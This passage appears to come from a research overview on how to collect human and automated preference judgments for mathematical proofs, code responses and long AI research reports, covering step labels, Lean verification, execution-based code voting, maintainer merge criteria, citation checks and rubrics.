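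Researchers have tried generating step labels automatically to avoid the cost of collecting them. A common method has a language model continue from each step many times and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. This method can miss errors like the one in the flawed divisibility proof, because continuing from that proof's fourth step leads straight to a true conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on human step labels, and it averaged 56.5 on ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd, which used the automatic method, averaged 31.5. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole gap, but human labels still seem to matter in more recent work. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step with an estimated validity below 0.5 as the error. In its ProcessBench results, a model with large-scale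 step supervision did best, and a model trained on automatically inferred labels did very badly.

For preference pairs, first-error labels usually give the most information for the annotator's effort. They include a verdict on the whole proof, and asking for a one-sentence reason makes that verdict easy to audit. An annotator can stop reading a proof at a fatal error, because nothing after it can make the argument as written valid, but has to read the whole proof before accepting it. Finding an error in one response also doesn't show that the other is sound.

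A valid proof should beat a faulty one. If both are faulty, the default should be a tie. Preferring the proof whose first error comes later would reward padding, since adding a few trivial steps at the start pushes the error further down.

### Models that reject unfamiliar solutions

A team might use a language model to screen solutions before paying experts, but the model may reject many correct solutions that use an unusual method. *Beyond the Answer Key* (Mazdarani and Toxtli, 2026) found this even with simple linear equations. Three open-weight models accepted 92 to 98 per cent of correct conventional solutions but rejected 76 to 85 per cent of correct unusual ones. For $4x + 7 = 2x - 5$, a conventional solution begins by subtracting $2x$ from both sides, while an equally valid unusual one first doubles both sides, giving $8x + 14 = 4x - 10$.

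The models also became much worse at finding errors. Across all the unusual solutions, both correct and faulty, they correctly identified the first error, or reported that there was none, only 14 to 24 per cent of the time. Some faulty solutions contained a wrong step but still ended with the correct final answer. In these cases, GPT-OSS 20B recognised that the answer was right only 68 per cent of the time when the derivation was unusual, compared with 97 per cent when it was conventional.

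After further training on explanations refined by another model, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 95 per cent of correct unusual solutions, up from 24 per cent. But it caught 57 per cent of the bad steps in unusual solutions with correct final answers, down from 72 per cent. These were small models on a narrow task, and larger ones may do better. Still, a screening model shouldn't discard anything until the team has tested it on valid solutions that use unusual methods. Human annotators with a reference solution might also reject such solutions, so their guidelines should state that a different method isn't an error.

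### What a Lean check settles

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program accepts a proof only if every inference follows from the definitions and rules. For the divisibility problem, the statement might be

`theorem div24 (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : 24 ∣ n^3 - n`

and once Lean accepts a complete proof of it, nobody needs to search that proof for a bad step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the prompt asked. If both responses are Lean proofs and both pass, they tie on correctness.

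Checking proofs written in ordinary prose is harder. A Lean proof of the theorem above shows that the theorem is true, but it doesn't help in choosing between two responses that both reach it. Checking only the fourth step may not help either, because its claim, that 8 divides $(n-1)(n+1)$ when $n$ is odd, is true and Lean can prove it. The flaw is in the reason given for the claim, that the product of any two even numbers is a multiple of 8. Someone has to formalise that reason before Lean can verify the counterexample of 2 and 6. If they add that the even numbers are consecutive, the statement becomes true and the formal version no longer contains the error.

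*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to handle both problems. It breaks a prose proof into small inferences, selects the suspicious ones and turns each into an explicit claim. A simple program checks plain arithmetic, and a language model writes Lean statements and proofs for the other claims. Lean's result counts only if a separate check finds that the formal statement matches the original.

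FaithSieve was tested on GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad-style problems. Doctoral students in mathematics had labelled the first error in each faulty proof. GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right label for 72.3 per cent of the proofs when asked directly, and for 81.4 per cent when used with FaithSieve. Overall verdicts improved only because FaithSieve rejected fewer correct proofs (14 of 153, instead of 33). The two methods each accepted 8 of the 197 faulty proofs.

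When the check that the statements match was removed or loosened, accuracy fell to 70.9 per cent, lower than GPT-5.4 achieved when asked directly. But the check is far from reliable. Two experts judged 20 of 135 formal statements unfaithful, and the system had accepted 13 of those 20. Some had added assumptions, as in the divisibility example, and others were trivially true. FaithSieve also used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as asking GPT-5.4 directly, though that probably still costs much less than hours of expert time.

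When Lean fails to find a proof, that is only weak evidence against the original argument. The search may have run out of time, or Lean's mathematical library may lack the necessary definitions. FaithSieve treats such cases as inconclusive, and anyone collecting labels should do the same.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) explores a method that falls between ordinary reading and Lean and takes less work than Lean. A model rewrites the proof as separate modules and checks each one without translating it into a formal language. On Hard2Verify, the method was no better than the baseline at catching every error in a proof, but it did better than the baseline on a benchmark of research papers.

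### Judging the explanation

Once two proofs are known to be correct, people still have to decide which is better explained. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) compares the style of two proofs only when both are correct, because models that fail to solve a problem often write elegant but wrong proofs. Annotators who give one overall preference could easily reward that elegance.

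Petrov and colleagues measured wordiness by having a model shorten each proof as far as possible without changing the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as their shortened versions. But the best length depends on the reader, since an expert can fill in steps that a student needs to see. Heavy calculation is also tedious to check, but it is less likely to skip a small, important step.

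The valid divisibility proof relies on the fact that one of two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 4. Another valid proof could write the numbers as $2k$ and $2k+2$, so that their product is $4k(k+1)$, and use the fact that $k(k+1)$ is always even. A mathematician may find the second proof needlessly long, but it may be the first version that shows a student where the 8 comes from. Annotators therefore need to know who the proof is for, and should record which proof they prefer separately from their verdict on correctness.

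Keeping the two kinds of pair separate would also make prefix accuracy easier to interpret, because an average over both would hide any difference between them. Wordiness and tone are often obvious from the first few lines, so the opening might predict the preferred proof well when both are valid, but hardly at all when one has a small error that makes it invalid.

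## Collecting judgments on code

Reading a program from the top is a poor way to judge it, because its quality depends largely on what it does when someone runs it, and one line anywhere can change that. Suppose a prompt asks for a Python function that merges overlapping intervals, so that [1,3] and [2,6] become [1,6]. One response contains this function:

```python
def merge(intervals):
    intervals = sorted(intervals)
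    merged = []
    start, end = intervals[0]
    for s, e in intervals[1:]:
        if s <= end:
            end = max(end, e)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
            start, end = s, e
    merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The other response has the same function without line 11, the second `merged.append([start, end])`.

The loop tracks one interval at a time and extends it while the next one overlaps. It saves the interval only when it reaches a gap. No gap follows the last interval, so line 11 has to save it. Given `[[1,3],[2,6],[8,10]]`, the correct function returns `[[1,6],[8,10]]` and the faulty one returns `[[1,6]]`.

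A judge who sees only the first ten lines of each function has to guess, because those lines are identical. A judge with the full text can find the error by asking what happens to the last interval. Checking for a line after the loop is unreliable, because another correct version puts the first interval into `merged` before the loop and extends it there, so it needs no such line. A judge who runs both functions can immediately see that one output lacks [8,10].

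But a run shows only what happens on the inputs someone tries. If line 6 of the correct function used `<` instead of `<=`, it would still give the right output for this list. It would fail only when one interval starts where another ends, as with [1,3] and [3,5]. Both original functions also crash on an empty list, which doesn't help in choosing between them but would matter to a user.

Some differences between programs show early. An import may show that a response needs a library the user can't install, and a nested loop near the top may mean the program will be slow on long lists. How well openings predict preferences for code therefore depends on the kinds of pairs a team collects.

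### The prose around the code

A chat reply usually surrounds code with an explanation, which can give the answer first even though the code doesn't. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users compare programs written by two unnamed models. The site instructed the models never to start with a code block and always to explain their solution. The first 50 tokens of such a response may contain no code.

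If the faulty interval function follows a clear, friendly description of the algorithm and the correct one follows a curt sentence, a judge who sees only the openings may well choose the faulty response. If openings predicted the winner well across many such pairs, people might be voting on the explanations, or models that write better code might also write better explanations. Cutting the prose and the code separately would help distinguish these two possibilities.

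Comments inside the code can have the same effect as the prose around it. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) removed comments by default when testing judgments of correctness, efficiency and security. It warns that comments written by a language model may make faulty code "sound right". Removing comments is sensible when judging whether a program works, but not when judging whether a colleague could maintain it.

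### Voting after running the code

BigCodeArena launched in February 2025 with ten language models. A user types a request, and the site extracts the code from both responses and runs it in isolated environments. It shows the results together once both programs have finished, so a faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through a running web page or game, edit the code and run it again. They then vote for one response, a tie or "both bad", and can also rate aspects such as correctness, efficiency and maintainability.

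In five months, Zhuo and colleagues collected about 14,100 conversations in ten languages, from unpaid users and 15 volunteer experts. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run.

People can stop testing a running program early, just as they can stop reading a text early. Of 5,557 recorded sessions with a running interface, 72 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less. That is enough time to see a broken layout, but people could easily miss a bug that appears on the third level of a game or after an unusual form entry.

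The votes were still fairly reproducible. Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 of the conversations and voted again, with up to ten minutes for each. One matched the original vote 80.4 per cent of the time and the other 86.0 per cent, and they agreed with each other 83.2 per cent of the time. The annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* matched the original label on only 59 per cent of chat pairs, but the tasks and annotators differed too much to attribute the whole gap to running the code.

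Zhuo and colleagues had 15 language models judge pairs of code responses with and without execution results, such as error messages and screenshots. The models had to choose one response or a tie. Adding the results raised agreement with human votes for 13 of the models. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6 to 63.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 58.7 to 66.2, while InternVL3-78B's fell from 57.3 to 46.8. The voters had seen the programs run, so some of the improvement may come from giving the models the same evidence. The study did not ask people to judge the same pairs with and without running the code.

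Labels based on known solutions avoid that problem. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), a GPT-3.5 judge picked the correct program in 31 per cent of pairs without running code and in 71 per cent when it ran code. Judges that did not run code tended to favour incorrect programs by GPT-4 over correct existing solutions, possibly because of GPT-4's style.

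There is less evidence about people. *CoSQA+* (2024) reports 89.1 per cent accuracy for people judging code without a test program and 93.9 per cent for an AI agent that ran tests, but the judges differed as well as the evidence they had. A better experiment would randomly assign programmers to read or run the same pairs of programs, and use tests they can't see to decide which program in each pair is correct.

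### Why people still disagree after a run

Running the code doesn't always produce a clear winner. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reanalysed the BigCodeArena votes and counted near-ties, pairs of models in which each wins 40 to 60 per cent of the votes that aren't ties. Of 66 model pairs, 27 (41 per cent) were near-ties, compared with 6 of 34 (17.6 per cent) in Chatbot Arena, a similar site for general chat. Confirming which model people prefer in a typical near-tie on code would take over a thousand votes.

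The gap between 41 and 17.6 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee included BigCodeArena pairs with as few as 10 decisive votes but required at least 200 for Chatbot Arena. If one model in a pair really wins 70 per cent of the time, the pair would look like a near-tie about a third of the time with 10 votes, but almost never with 200. Small samples can also make real near-ties look decisive, so it isn't clear how far off the 41 per cent is. Lee also doesn't explain why there are 66 pairs when ten models can form only 45. Twelve models would form 66.

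Two models can also nearly tie overall when voters agree on every pair of programs, for example if one model always writes the better web page and the other always writes the better data analysis. The repeat votes by experts are better evidence of how much people disagree, and they suggest that roughly one vote in six would change with a different voter.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute most of the remaining disagreement to how people use the programs. Two programs may both run but handle errors or unusual inputs differently, so voters who try different things see different behaviour. Lee adds that people also care about readability, efficiency and ease of maintenance, which running the code doesn't fully show.

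Some differences between programs are matters of taste. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 experts rated 2,944 pairs of Python programs, with three experts rating each pair. The programs in a pair were meant to be equally correct but to differ in commenting, modularity, readability or complexity. In one example, two experts preferred a Fibonacci function with few comments, while the third strongly preferred a heavily commented version.

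That example also shows how a question about style can leave a bug unnoticed. The sparsely commented function rejects negative numbers but not zero. Given zero, it calls itself with −1 and −2, prints "Incorrect input" twice and crashes. Annotators need somewhere to report such a bug even when the question is only about comments.

### What to show annotators

Besides the responses, a team can show raters test results, a running interface, a diff (the lines a change adds and removes) or the surrounding repository (the project's files and their history).

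| What annotators see | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the output is right on chosen inputs | Inputs nobody tested, and how easy the code is to maintain |
| Running interface | Layout, controls and how the program responds to use | Rare situations, security holes and untidy code |
| Diff | What changed, how much, and in what style | Necessary changes that nobody made in other files |
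| Surrounding repository | Local conventions, existing functions to reuse, and other copies of a bug | Behaviour that appears only in a run |

One test with a known answer is enough to judge the interval functions. For a travel website, annotators need to use the page, and a short list of things to try would make their votes more comparable. They should also record what they tried, so that a reviewer can tell a difference in taste from a bug that only one of them found.

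Security is difficult to judge even for people with time and experience. Liu and colleagues had 18 developers compare pairs of programs in which one was known to be better, with three developers judging each pair. The majority chose the better program in 84.9 per cent of pairs that tested correctness but only 59.7 per cent of those that tested security. An insecure program can work perfectly in ordinary use, so judging these pairs requires a security scanner or a specialist. The developers' confidence ratings wouldn't have identified the unreliable labels, because they were high or very high on every security pair.

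Careful judgments also take time. The three developers each spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, or about 23 minutes per pair in total. When the same team judged pairs in which neither program was known to be better, only 145 pairs from 309 tasks had no conflicting preferences.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Professional programmers mostly change existing projects rather than write short functions from scratch. A maintainer, someone responsible for a project, reviews each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the main code, based only partly on whether it passes the tests.

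In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They would not have merged about half of the changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to feedback, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models in normal use.

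The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, without being told who wrote them, and accepted only 68 per cent. Standards may have changed since the original decisions, and the reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. Even so, one maintainer's verdict is a noisy label. METR's estimate that half of the AI changes would fail adjusts for this noise.

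FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition, reduces this noise by setting the standard in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that maintainers write detailed criteria for tasks from their own projects and spend more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to be mergeable. Others, such as readability, usually affect only the score. Automated tests check each new change's behaviour, other programs check its style and size, and a language model judges qualities such as design, so maintainers don't review each change themselves.

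One check is that the tests a model writes for its own change must fail on the original, broken code. For the interval function, a test that checks only whether the output is a list would be useless because it would pass on both versions. A test that expects `[[1,6],[8,10]]` would fail on the broken version.

Another example shows why running the code may not be enough to judge it. A task asked models to add a helper function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For long warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but if someone later changed the helper to write to a file, each long warning would be split between the file and the screen. The maintainer had made proper use of the helper a condition for accepting the change. Only someone who reads the diff could object, because the output is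 currently the same as it would be if the helper printed every line.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43 per cent more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which includes fixing every instance of a bug when the prompt mentions only one. If a response repairs one function but leaves the same bug in another file, an annotator can find the deciding flaw only by searching the repository, because neither the opening nor the full text of the response shows it.

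At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 on the previous version. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Past merges are also imperfect labels. In 80 per cent of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, partly because Cognition's reviews often found subtle problems in the original.

Teams collecting preferences can use this approach by having a maintainer write the blockers before anyone sees the responses. A change that passes them all beats one that doesn't, and annotators state a preference on style only when both pass. Forty hours of preparation is far too much for a single pair, but spread over 100 responses to the same task, it comes to 24 minutes each.

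## Collecting judgments on long research reports

The evidence for a report's summary comes pages later, or isn't in the report at all. Many of the reports annotators now compare come from deep research systems, AI tools that search the web and write long answers with citations.

Suppose a winery asks two such systems which technology removes alcohol from wine with the least loss of aroma. Report A's short, confident summary recommends buying a spinning cone column, on the grounds that it works at 26 to 45 °C and recovers all of the aroma. Page six repeats these figures and cites a journal article. Report B's summary is harder to read. It also favours the spinning cone column, but warns that some aroma is lost and that the published trials were small, and advises a test run. Page six goes through the trials one by one, with a source for each.

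Report A has the better summary, but its evidence is weaker than Report B's. The article it cites is about GoLo, a different technology that has no moving parts and operates under different conditions, so the article supports neither figure. Report B's sources do contain the results it attributes to them.

Both reports are invented, but the mistake comes from a real report by Google's Gemini Deep Research, where Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found it for *CompareDR*. That report cited the GoLo article to support its claims about temperatures and complete aroma recovery for a spinning cone column.

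Someone who reads only the two summaries will probably prefer Report A. So will many people who read both reports to the end, because page six matches the summary and has a citation. Only someone who opens the cited article can see the problem. A reader who knows the mathematics can find the bad step in a proof by reading the whole proof, but finding the deciding flaw in a report may require comparing it with another document.

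### What a summary shows and what it can hide

| Quality | What the summary can show | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to the request | Whether there is an answer to the question asked | A body that answers an easier question |
| Coverage | Which topics the report lists | A topic that gets one sentence later, or none |
| Reasoning | The conclusions | A missing step between evidence and conclusion |
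| Consistency | Contradictions within the summary | Results in the body that point the other way |
| Source support | Very little | Sources that are irrelevant, weak or out of date |
| Readability | The style of the first page | Repetition and disorder on later pages |

Finding a contradiction between the summary and the body requires reading both. *TVIR* (2026), a benchmark for reports that combine text and images, counts each contradiction once, however many times the report repeats it. One of its examples is a report whose conclusion calls success almost certain, although its results make success unlikely.

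Problems in how sections fit together can matter more than clumsy prose. *ReportLogic* (2026) evaluated the reasoning in long research reports. The most damaging failures it found included constraints introduced in an early section but ignored in the later argument, and conclusions with a missing step. For example, one report asserted that government policy would expand a market for laboratory devices, but named no policy that would lead anyone to buy one.

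Good writing also doesn't reliably indicate good sourcing. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used an automated judge to score 28 systems separately on writing and evidence. GPT-5.2, working without web search, scored 83.9 out of 100 for insight but 1.4 for citation coverage. OpenAI's o3-mini, also without search, scored lower for insight (52.7) and higher for citation coverage (33.7). Both models are old, so these scores don't describe current systems.

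### A protocol for reading both reports in full

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, wanted to stop annotators from choosing a report after skimming its first few paragraphs. The worry is reasonable, since annotators in the mouse-tracking study often chose before they had finished much shorter texts. Lv and colleagues told annotators to work in this order:

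1. Read the prompt and note what it asks for, including any sub-questions, the scope, the intended audience and the format.
2. Read one report in full and then the other, without comparing them.
3. Go back over both reports side by side and compare them on alignment with the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence.
4. Choose a report and write one to three sentences giving the main reason.

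Annotators had to pick a winner. If the four qualities pointed in different directions, alignment counted most, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence.

The team recruited 16 annotators with at least a master's degree. Each first had to match the team's verdict on 80 per cent of 20 practice pairs. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. Hidden pairs with known answers made up 5 per cent of every batch. The guidelines asked annotators to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair, and the team flagged and reassigned any pair finished in under 3 minutes.

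The note-taking step takes little effort and may be the most useful. Someone who has written down five sub-questions can see that a report answers only four, which is otherwise easy to miss when the report is fluent.

The time target is harder to defend. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading two 1,800-word reports once would take the full 15 minutes, leaving no time to compare them. The three-minute flag would catch someone who barely looked, but not someone who spent five minutes on the summaries. A team with longer reports should base both times on the word count. The page also shows the two reports side by side, so reading them separately depends on the annotators' cooperation.

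Accuracy is not one of the four qualities. Under the guidelines, annotators should check whether citations support the claims around them, but most people could check only a few citations in 15 minutes. Contradictions between sections count under coherence, which has the lowest priority, so a report that contradicts itself wins the tie-break if it fits the request slightly better.

The choice of pairs also limits what a model can learn from the labels. Before annotation, human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident factual errors, muddled citations or shallow collections of facts, and kept the best two for each prompt. Annotators therefore compare reports of similar quality, but the filtering also removes many of the flaws that appear late in a report, which annotators are supposed to find by reading it in full.

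Lv and colleagues did not compare the reading procedure with ordinary reading, so we don't know whether it made people read further or choose differently. The experiment with a flaw planted late in the report would show this. It would use one version of the flaw that is visible in the text and another that is visible only in a cited source.

Across 5,651 pairs of reports, two annotators chose the same report 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts.

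Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 per cent as a practical upper bound for any model that predicts these labels. That is right if some pairs have an obvious winner and annotators choose at random on the rest. But if every pair has a better report and each annotator independently misses it 17 per cent of the time, two annotators would still agree about 71 per cent of the time, while a perfect judge would match the majority of three on 92 per cent of pairs. The share of unanimous pairs is the same in both cases, so three labels per pair can't distinguish them. Collecting seven labels per pair on a small sample could. This would help decide how many annotators to pay for, because adding annotators corrects for individual mistakes but doesn't help with pairs on which they choose at random.

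Lv and colleagues published this protocol, so others can at least criticise it. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent language-processing papers in which people judged long texts. Only about half included the annotators' guidelines or explained why the researchers had chosen the qualities being judged.

### What an overall preference can measure

Experts who take longer still disagree. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) hired five experts, four of them with doctorates, to read reports on computer science questions and rank three at a time. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, or at least 15 minutes per report, compared with the 5 to 7.5 minutes that Lv and colleagues asked for. Two experts ranked each of 200 sets, which cost about $10,000 at the average pay of $31 an hour.

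The two experts agreed on 55 per cent of pairs. They could record ties, and a pair counted as a disagreement if only one of them did. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit for these pairs raises agreement to 82.9 per cent, but it could raise agreement to at most 77.5 per cent, even if all the remaining pairs were of this kind. Full credit would fit the reported figure, and would mean that the experts chose opposite winners in about 17 per cent of pairs.

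Agreement also depends on which systems a team compares. It was 73.1 per cent when a strong system was compared with a weak one, and 55.3 per cent when the two best systems were compared. A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that the pairs were easy to judge.

The study mainly aimed to test whether people's preferences can validate an automated benchmark, ScholarQA-CS2. The benchmark uses a language model to score each report for coverage of the necessary points, relevance, the share of claims that their citations support, and the share of citations that support their claims. For individual reports, the correlation (a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that allows for ties) between the benchmark's scores and the experts' rankings was only 0.25. When the researchers averaged over reports to rank the six systems, the correlation was 0.40.

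Averaging helps because experts care about different things. One expert's rankings followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another's gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Such differences can decide the winner on a single question, but they partly cancel out over many questions, so a system that usually writes better reports will usually come out ahead. This is why Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences to rank systems but not to judge individual reports.

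Their evidence for the system rankings is thin, though. Six systems form only 15 pairs, and removing one of them, Elicit, raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.70. The researchers put every report into the same format and suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse to the experts.

The evidence for judging each quality separately is stronger. When experts familiar with the topic gave an overall preference, it matched the benchmark's coverage score on 25 per cent of pairs. When they rated coverage directly, the match rose to 58.3 per cent. For experts judging answers to their own questions, the figures were 25.3 and 60 per cent. These estimates are imprecise because the two groups judged only 60 and 75 pairs respectively, but the gap is large in both. The overall preference was a bad test of the coverage score because it mixed coverage with everything else the experts cared about. Separate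 ratings roughly doubled the time, to 90 minutes for three reports.

Agreement with the benchmark did not improve for every quality. Among experts familiar with the topic, agreement on whether citations supported the claims fell slightly, from 53.3 to 50 per cent. The experts chose which claims to check, so their judgments and the benchmark's often covered different sentences.

Averaging can't make up for something nobody checked, though, so more preferences won't reveal Report A's error unless someone opens the GoLo article.

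Scores for whole reports also mix different qualities. For the benchmark *DRBench Pro* (2026), three PhD-level annotators rated each of 72 reports from 1 to 10 for breadth, depth and overall quality, and the mean became the human reference. A developer could not tell from these scores whether a report lost points for its sources.

### Judging one section at a time

Judging reports section by section can show where one falls behind the other. An annotator might find that the two wine reports have equally good introductions, but that Report A is clearer on cost and Report B is better on aroma. Plotting these judgments by their position in the report would also give direct evidence of where reports tend to differ.

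The method works best when both reports cover similar topics in a similar order. If one report discusses cost in its own section and the other discusses it under each technology, the annotator needs to compare topics instead of sections. A missing section needs its own entry on the form, since the annotator has nothing to rate.

Two sections can each be good and still contradict each other, so annotators need a final question about the report as a whole. They should answer it after reading everything and be free to change their earlier ratings. If they can't change them, they may stick to their first scores, as may have happened in Gardiner's paragraph-by-paragraph experiment with student essays.

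### Checking claims and citations

A citation check tests whether the cited source supports the sentence citing it. This would expose the error in Report A, but it would miss claims without citations and claims that accurately repeat a bad source. A full claim check compares each claim with whatever evidence exists, including sources the report doesn't cite.

Checking a long report in full is slow and difficult, even for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say that one claim can take hours to check and a report may contain hundreds. They recruited PhD-level specialists to check 40 important or risky claims from each report, on questions from the specialists' own fields. The claims included hidden ones with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8 per cent of these correctly.

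That is worse than it sounds, because four-fifths of the hidden claims contained planted errors. If any kind of rejection counted as correct, someone who rejected every claim would have scored 80 per cent. To score as low as they did, the specialists must have accepted at least 24 per cent of the faulty claims.

They did much better as auditors. An AI agent checked the same claims and had to submit evidence whenever it disagreed with the existing label. The specialist then decided which case was stronger. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9 per cent. Some of the gain may come from looking at the claims again rather than from auditing. Still, it makes sense to give annotators a suspected error with the relevant passage instead of asking them to find every error themselves.

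Checking only a few citations takes less work. Hwang and colleagues did this by asking experts to choose five to eight central claims per report. The choice of claims matters because, if one of a report's 100 claims is fatally wrong, checking eight at random will find it only 8 per cent of the time.

An annotator can start with the summary, find the passage in the body that supports each conclusion, and open the source behind that passage. For Report A, this leads straight to the GoLo article. If the passage doesn't exist, or contains a weaker result than the summary, the annotator has found a different flaw without opening a source.

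Automated citation checks need supervision because they can be too lenient. In a follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that a language model had also checked. The researchers and the model agreed 69 per cent of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researcher had not.

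Some checks need facts about the source that aren't in the report. One task in *CompareDR* allowed only research from before May 2024. A report on housing relied on a study that its reference list dated only "2024". The study came out on 27 September 2024, so using it broke the rule.

### Rubrics for reports

A rubric divides the judgment into a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each. Lv and colleagues used their preference labels to train a model that writes a rubric for each prompt, and another language model scores both reports against it. In 65.7 per cent of held-out pairs, the report that people had preferred scored higher under the trained model's rubric. With a general rubric written by people, the figure was 48.8 per cent, about the same as guessing. General criteria such as clear structure probably couldn't separate reports that had already passed a quality filter.

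Rubrics can also give accuracy very little weight. Lv and colleagues print one for a report on common network failures, in which clear structure has a weight of 5 and technical errors have a weight of −2. The score is a weighted average:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$, between 0 and 1, is how well the report fits that criterion's description. The 13 weights in this rubric add up to 29. A report that fully fits the description for technical errors loses 2/29 of the scale, about 7 points out of 100. A report with no clear structure loses 5/29, about 17 points. With a rubric like this, Report A's tidy summary could easily outweigh its bad citation.

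People don't necessarily write better rubrics than models do. Hwang and colleagues asked experts who had just compared reports to rank three rubrics for the same question. A rubric that a model had compiled from several candidate lists of necessary points won 70 per cent of its comparisons, while one written by people won 28 per cent. The experts judged how complete and usable the rubrics looked, not whether they led to the right choice of report.

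A rubric, like the maintainers' criteria for code, is worth the effort of writing for a benchmark that compares many systems on 40 questions, but not for a collection with thousands of questions and two reports for each.

### Combining the methods

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 10–15 minutes requested per pair by Lv and colleagues; 45–50 minutes per three reports for Hwang and colleagues | Which quality decided it, and errors that nobody checked |
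| Section judgments | A full reading, plus a rating for each section | Contradictions between sections |
| Citation checks | Part of the extra 40–45 minutes per three reports for Hwang and colleagues | Claims without citations, and bad sources that the report repeats accurately |
| Full claim checks | Up to hours per claim | Poor coverage or structure, and claims outside the sample |
| Rubric | About 27 criteria per question in *CompareDR*, reusable for every report on it | Strengths and errors that its writers didn't anticipate |

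*CompareDR*, from November 2026, combines most of these methods, which makes it a good example of current practice. It covers 40 questions in Chinese and English and 360 reports from nine systems. Language models drafted criteria for each question, and people revised them before scoring began. Of the 1,099 final criteria, 776 apply to one report at a time and mostly concern whether it does what the prompt asked. The other 323 are for comparing two reports, mainly on reasoning, synthesis and readability.

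For each comparison, a language model finds the relevant passages in both reports and lists the important differences. If a judgment depends on a doubtful claim, another model opens the cited source and searches further if necessary. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order of the reports swapped. Wu and colleagues recorded 688 million tokens for the full evaluation, excluding 1,422 requests that had no usage data.

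The combined method matched a human reviewer's overall preference on 69 of 80 pairs. GPT-5.5 matched 67 when given both reports and asked which was better. With only 80 pairs, that difference is too small to show that the extra work improved agreement. One person supplied all the labels, so the comparison also can't separate that reviewer's taste from what most readers would prefer.

The method agreed with the reviewer least often on evidence, matching the verdict in 58.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 78.8 per cent for reasoning. Overall agreement stayed at 69 of 80 pairs when the judge could use the results of source checks, but the checks did change individual judgments. With the information about the GoLo article, the judge changed its rating of a rival report's advantage on one criterion from slight to clear.

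There are several possible explanations. The source checks may have been wrong, as some were, or the errors they found may have been too small to change the winner. Or the reviewer may not have opened the sources. Wu and colleagues didn't record how long the reviewer spent on each pair, and the published labels don't show which citations the reviewer followed. A team that wants its preferences to reflect evidence should log every source an annotator opens and ask for a separate verdict on the claims they checked. It could then compare the labels of annotators who opened the deciding source with those of annotators who didn't.

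## Whether automated judges notice errors late in a text

An automated judge processes every token of a text, while a human annotator can stop reading halfway. But the position of an error may still affect how much the error changes the judge's verdict, and this effect may differ between reward models and language-model judges.

A reward model usually computes its score from its internal state at the response's last token, as *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes. That state can draw on the whole response, but not necessarily on every part equally. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, tends to favour the first few tokens and those closest to the output, according to *Speculative Prefill* (2025).

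A language-model judge writes a verdict, sometimes after reasoning about the text. The prompt often contains both responses, so an error at the end of the first response falls in the middle of the judge's input.

### One planted error at different positions

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long responses released in March, includes a planted-error test. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 write responses to 100 general prompts at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They made two copies of each response and inserted a false statement in one and a similar true statement at the same point in the other, or did the same with a harmful and a harmless phrase. The judge was right if it preferred the copy with the true statement or harmless phrase.

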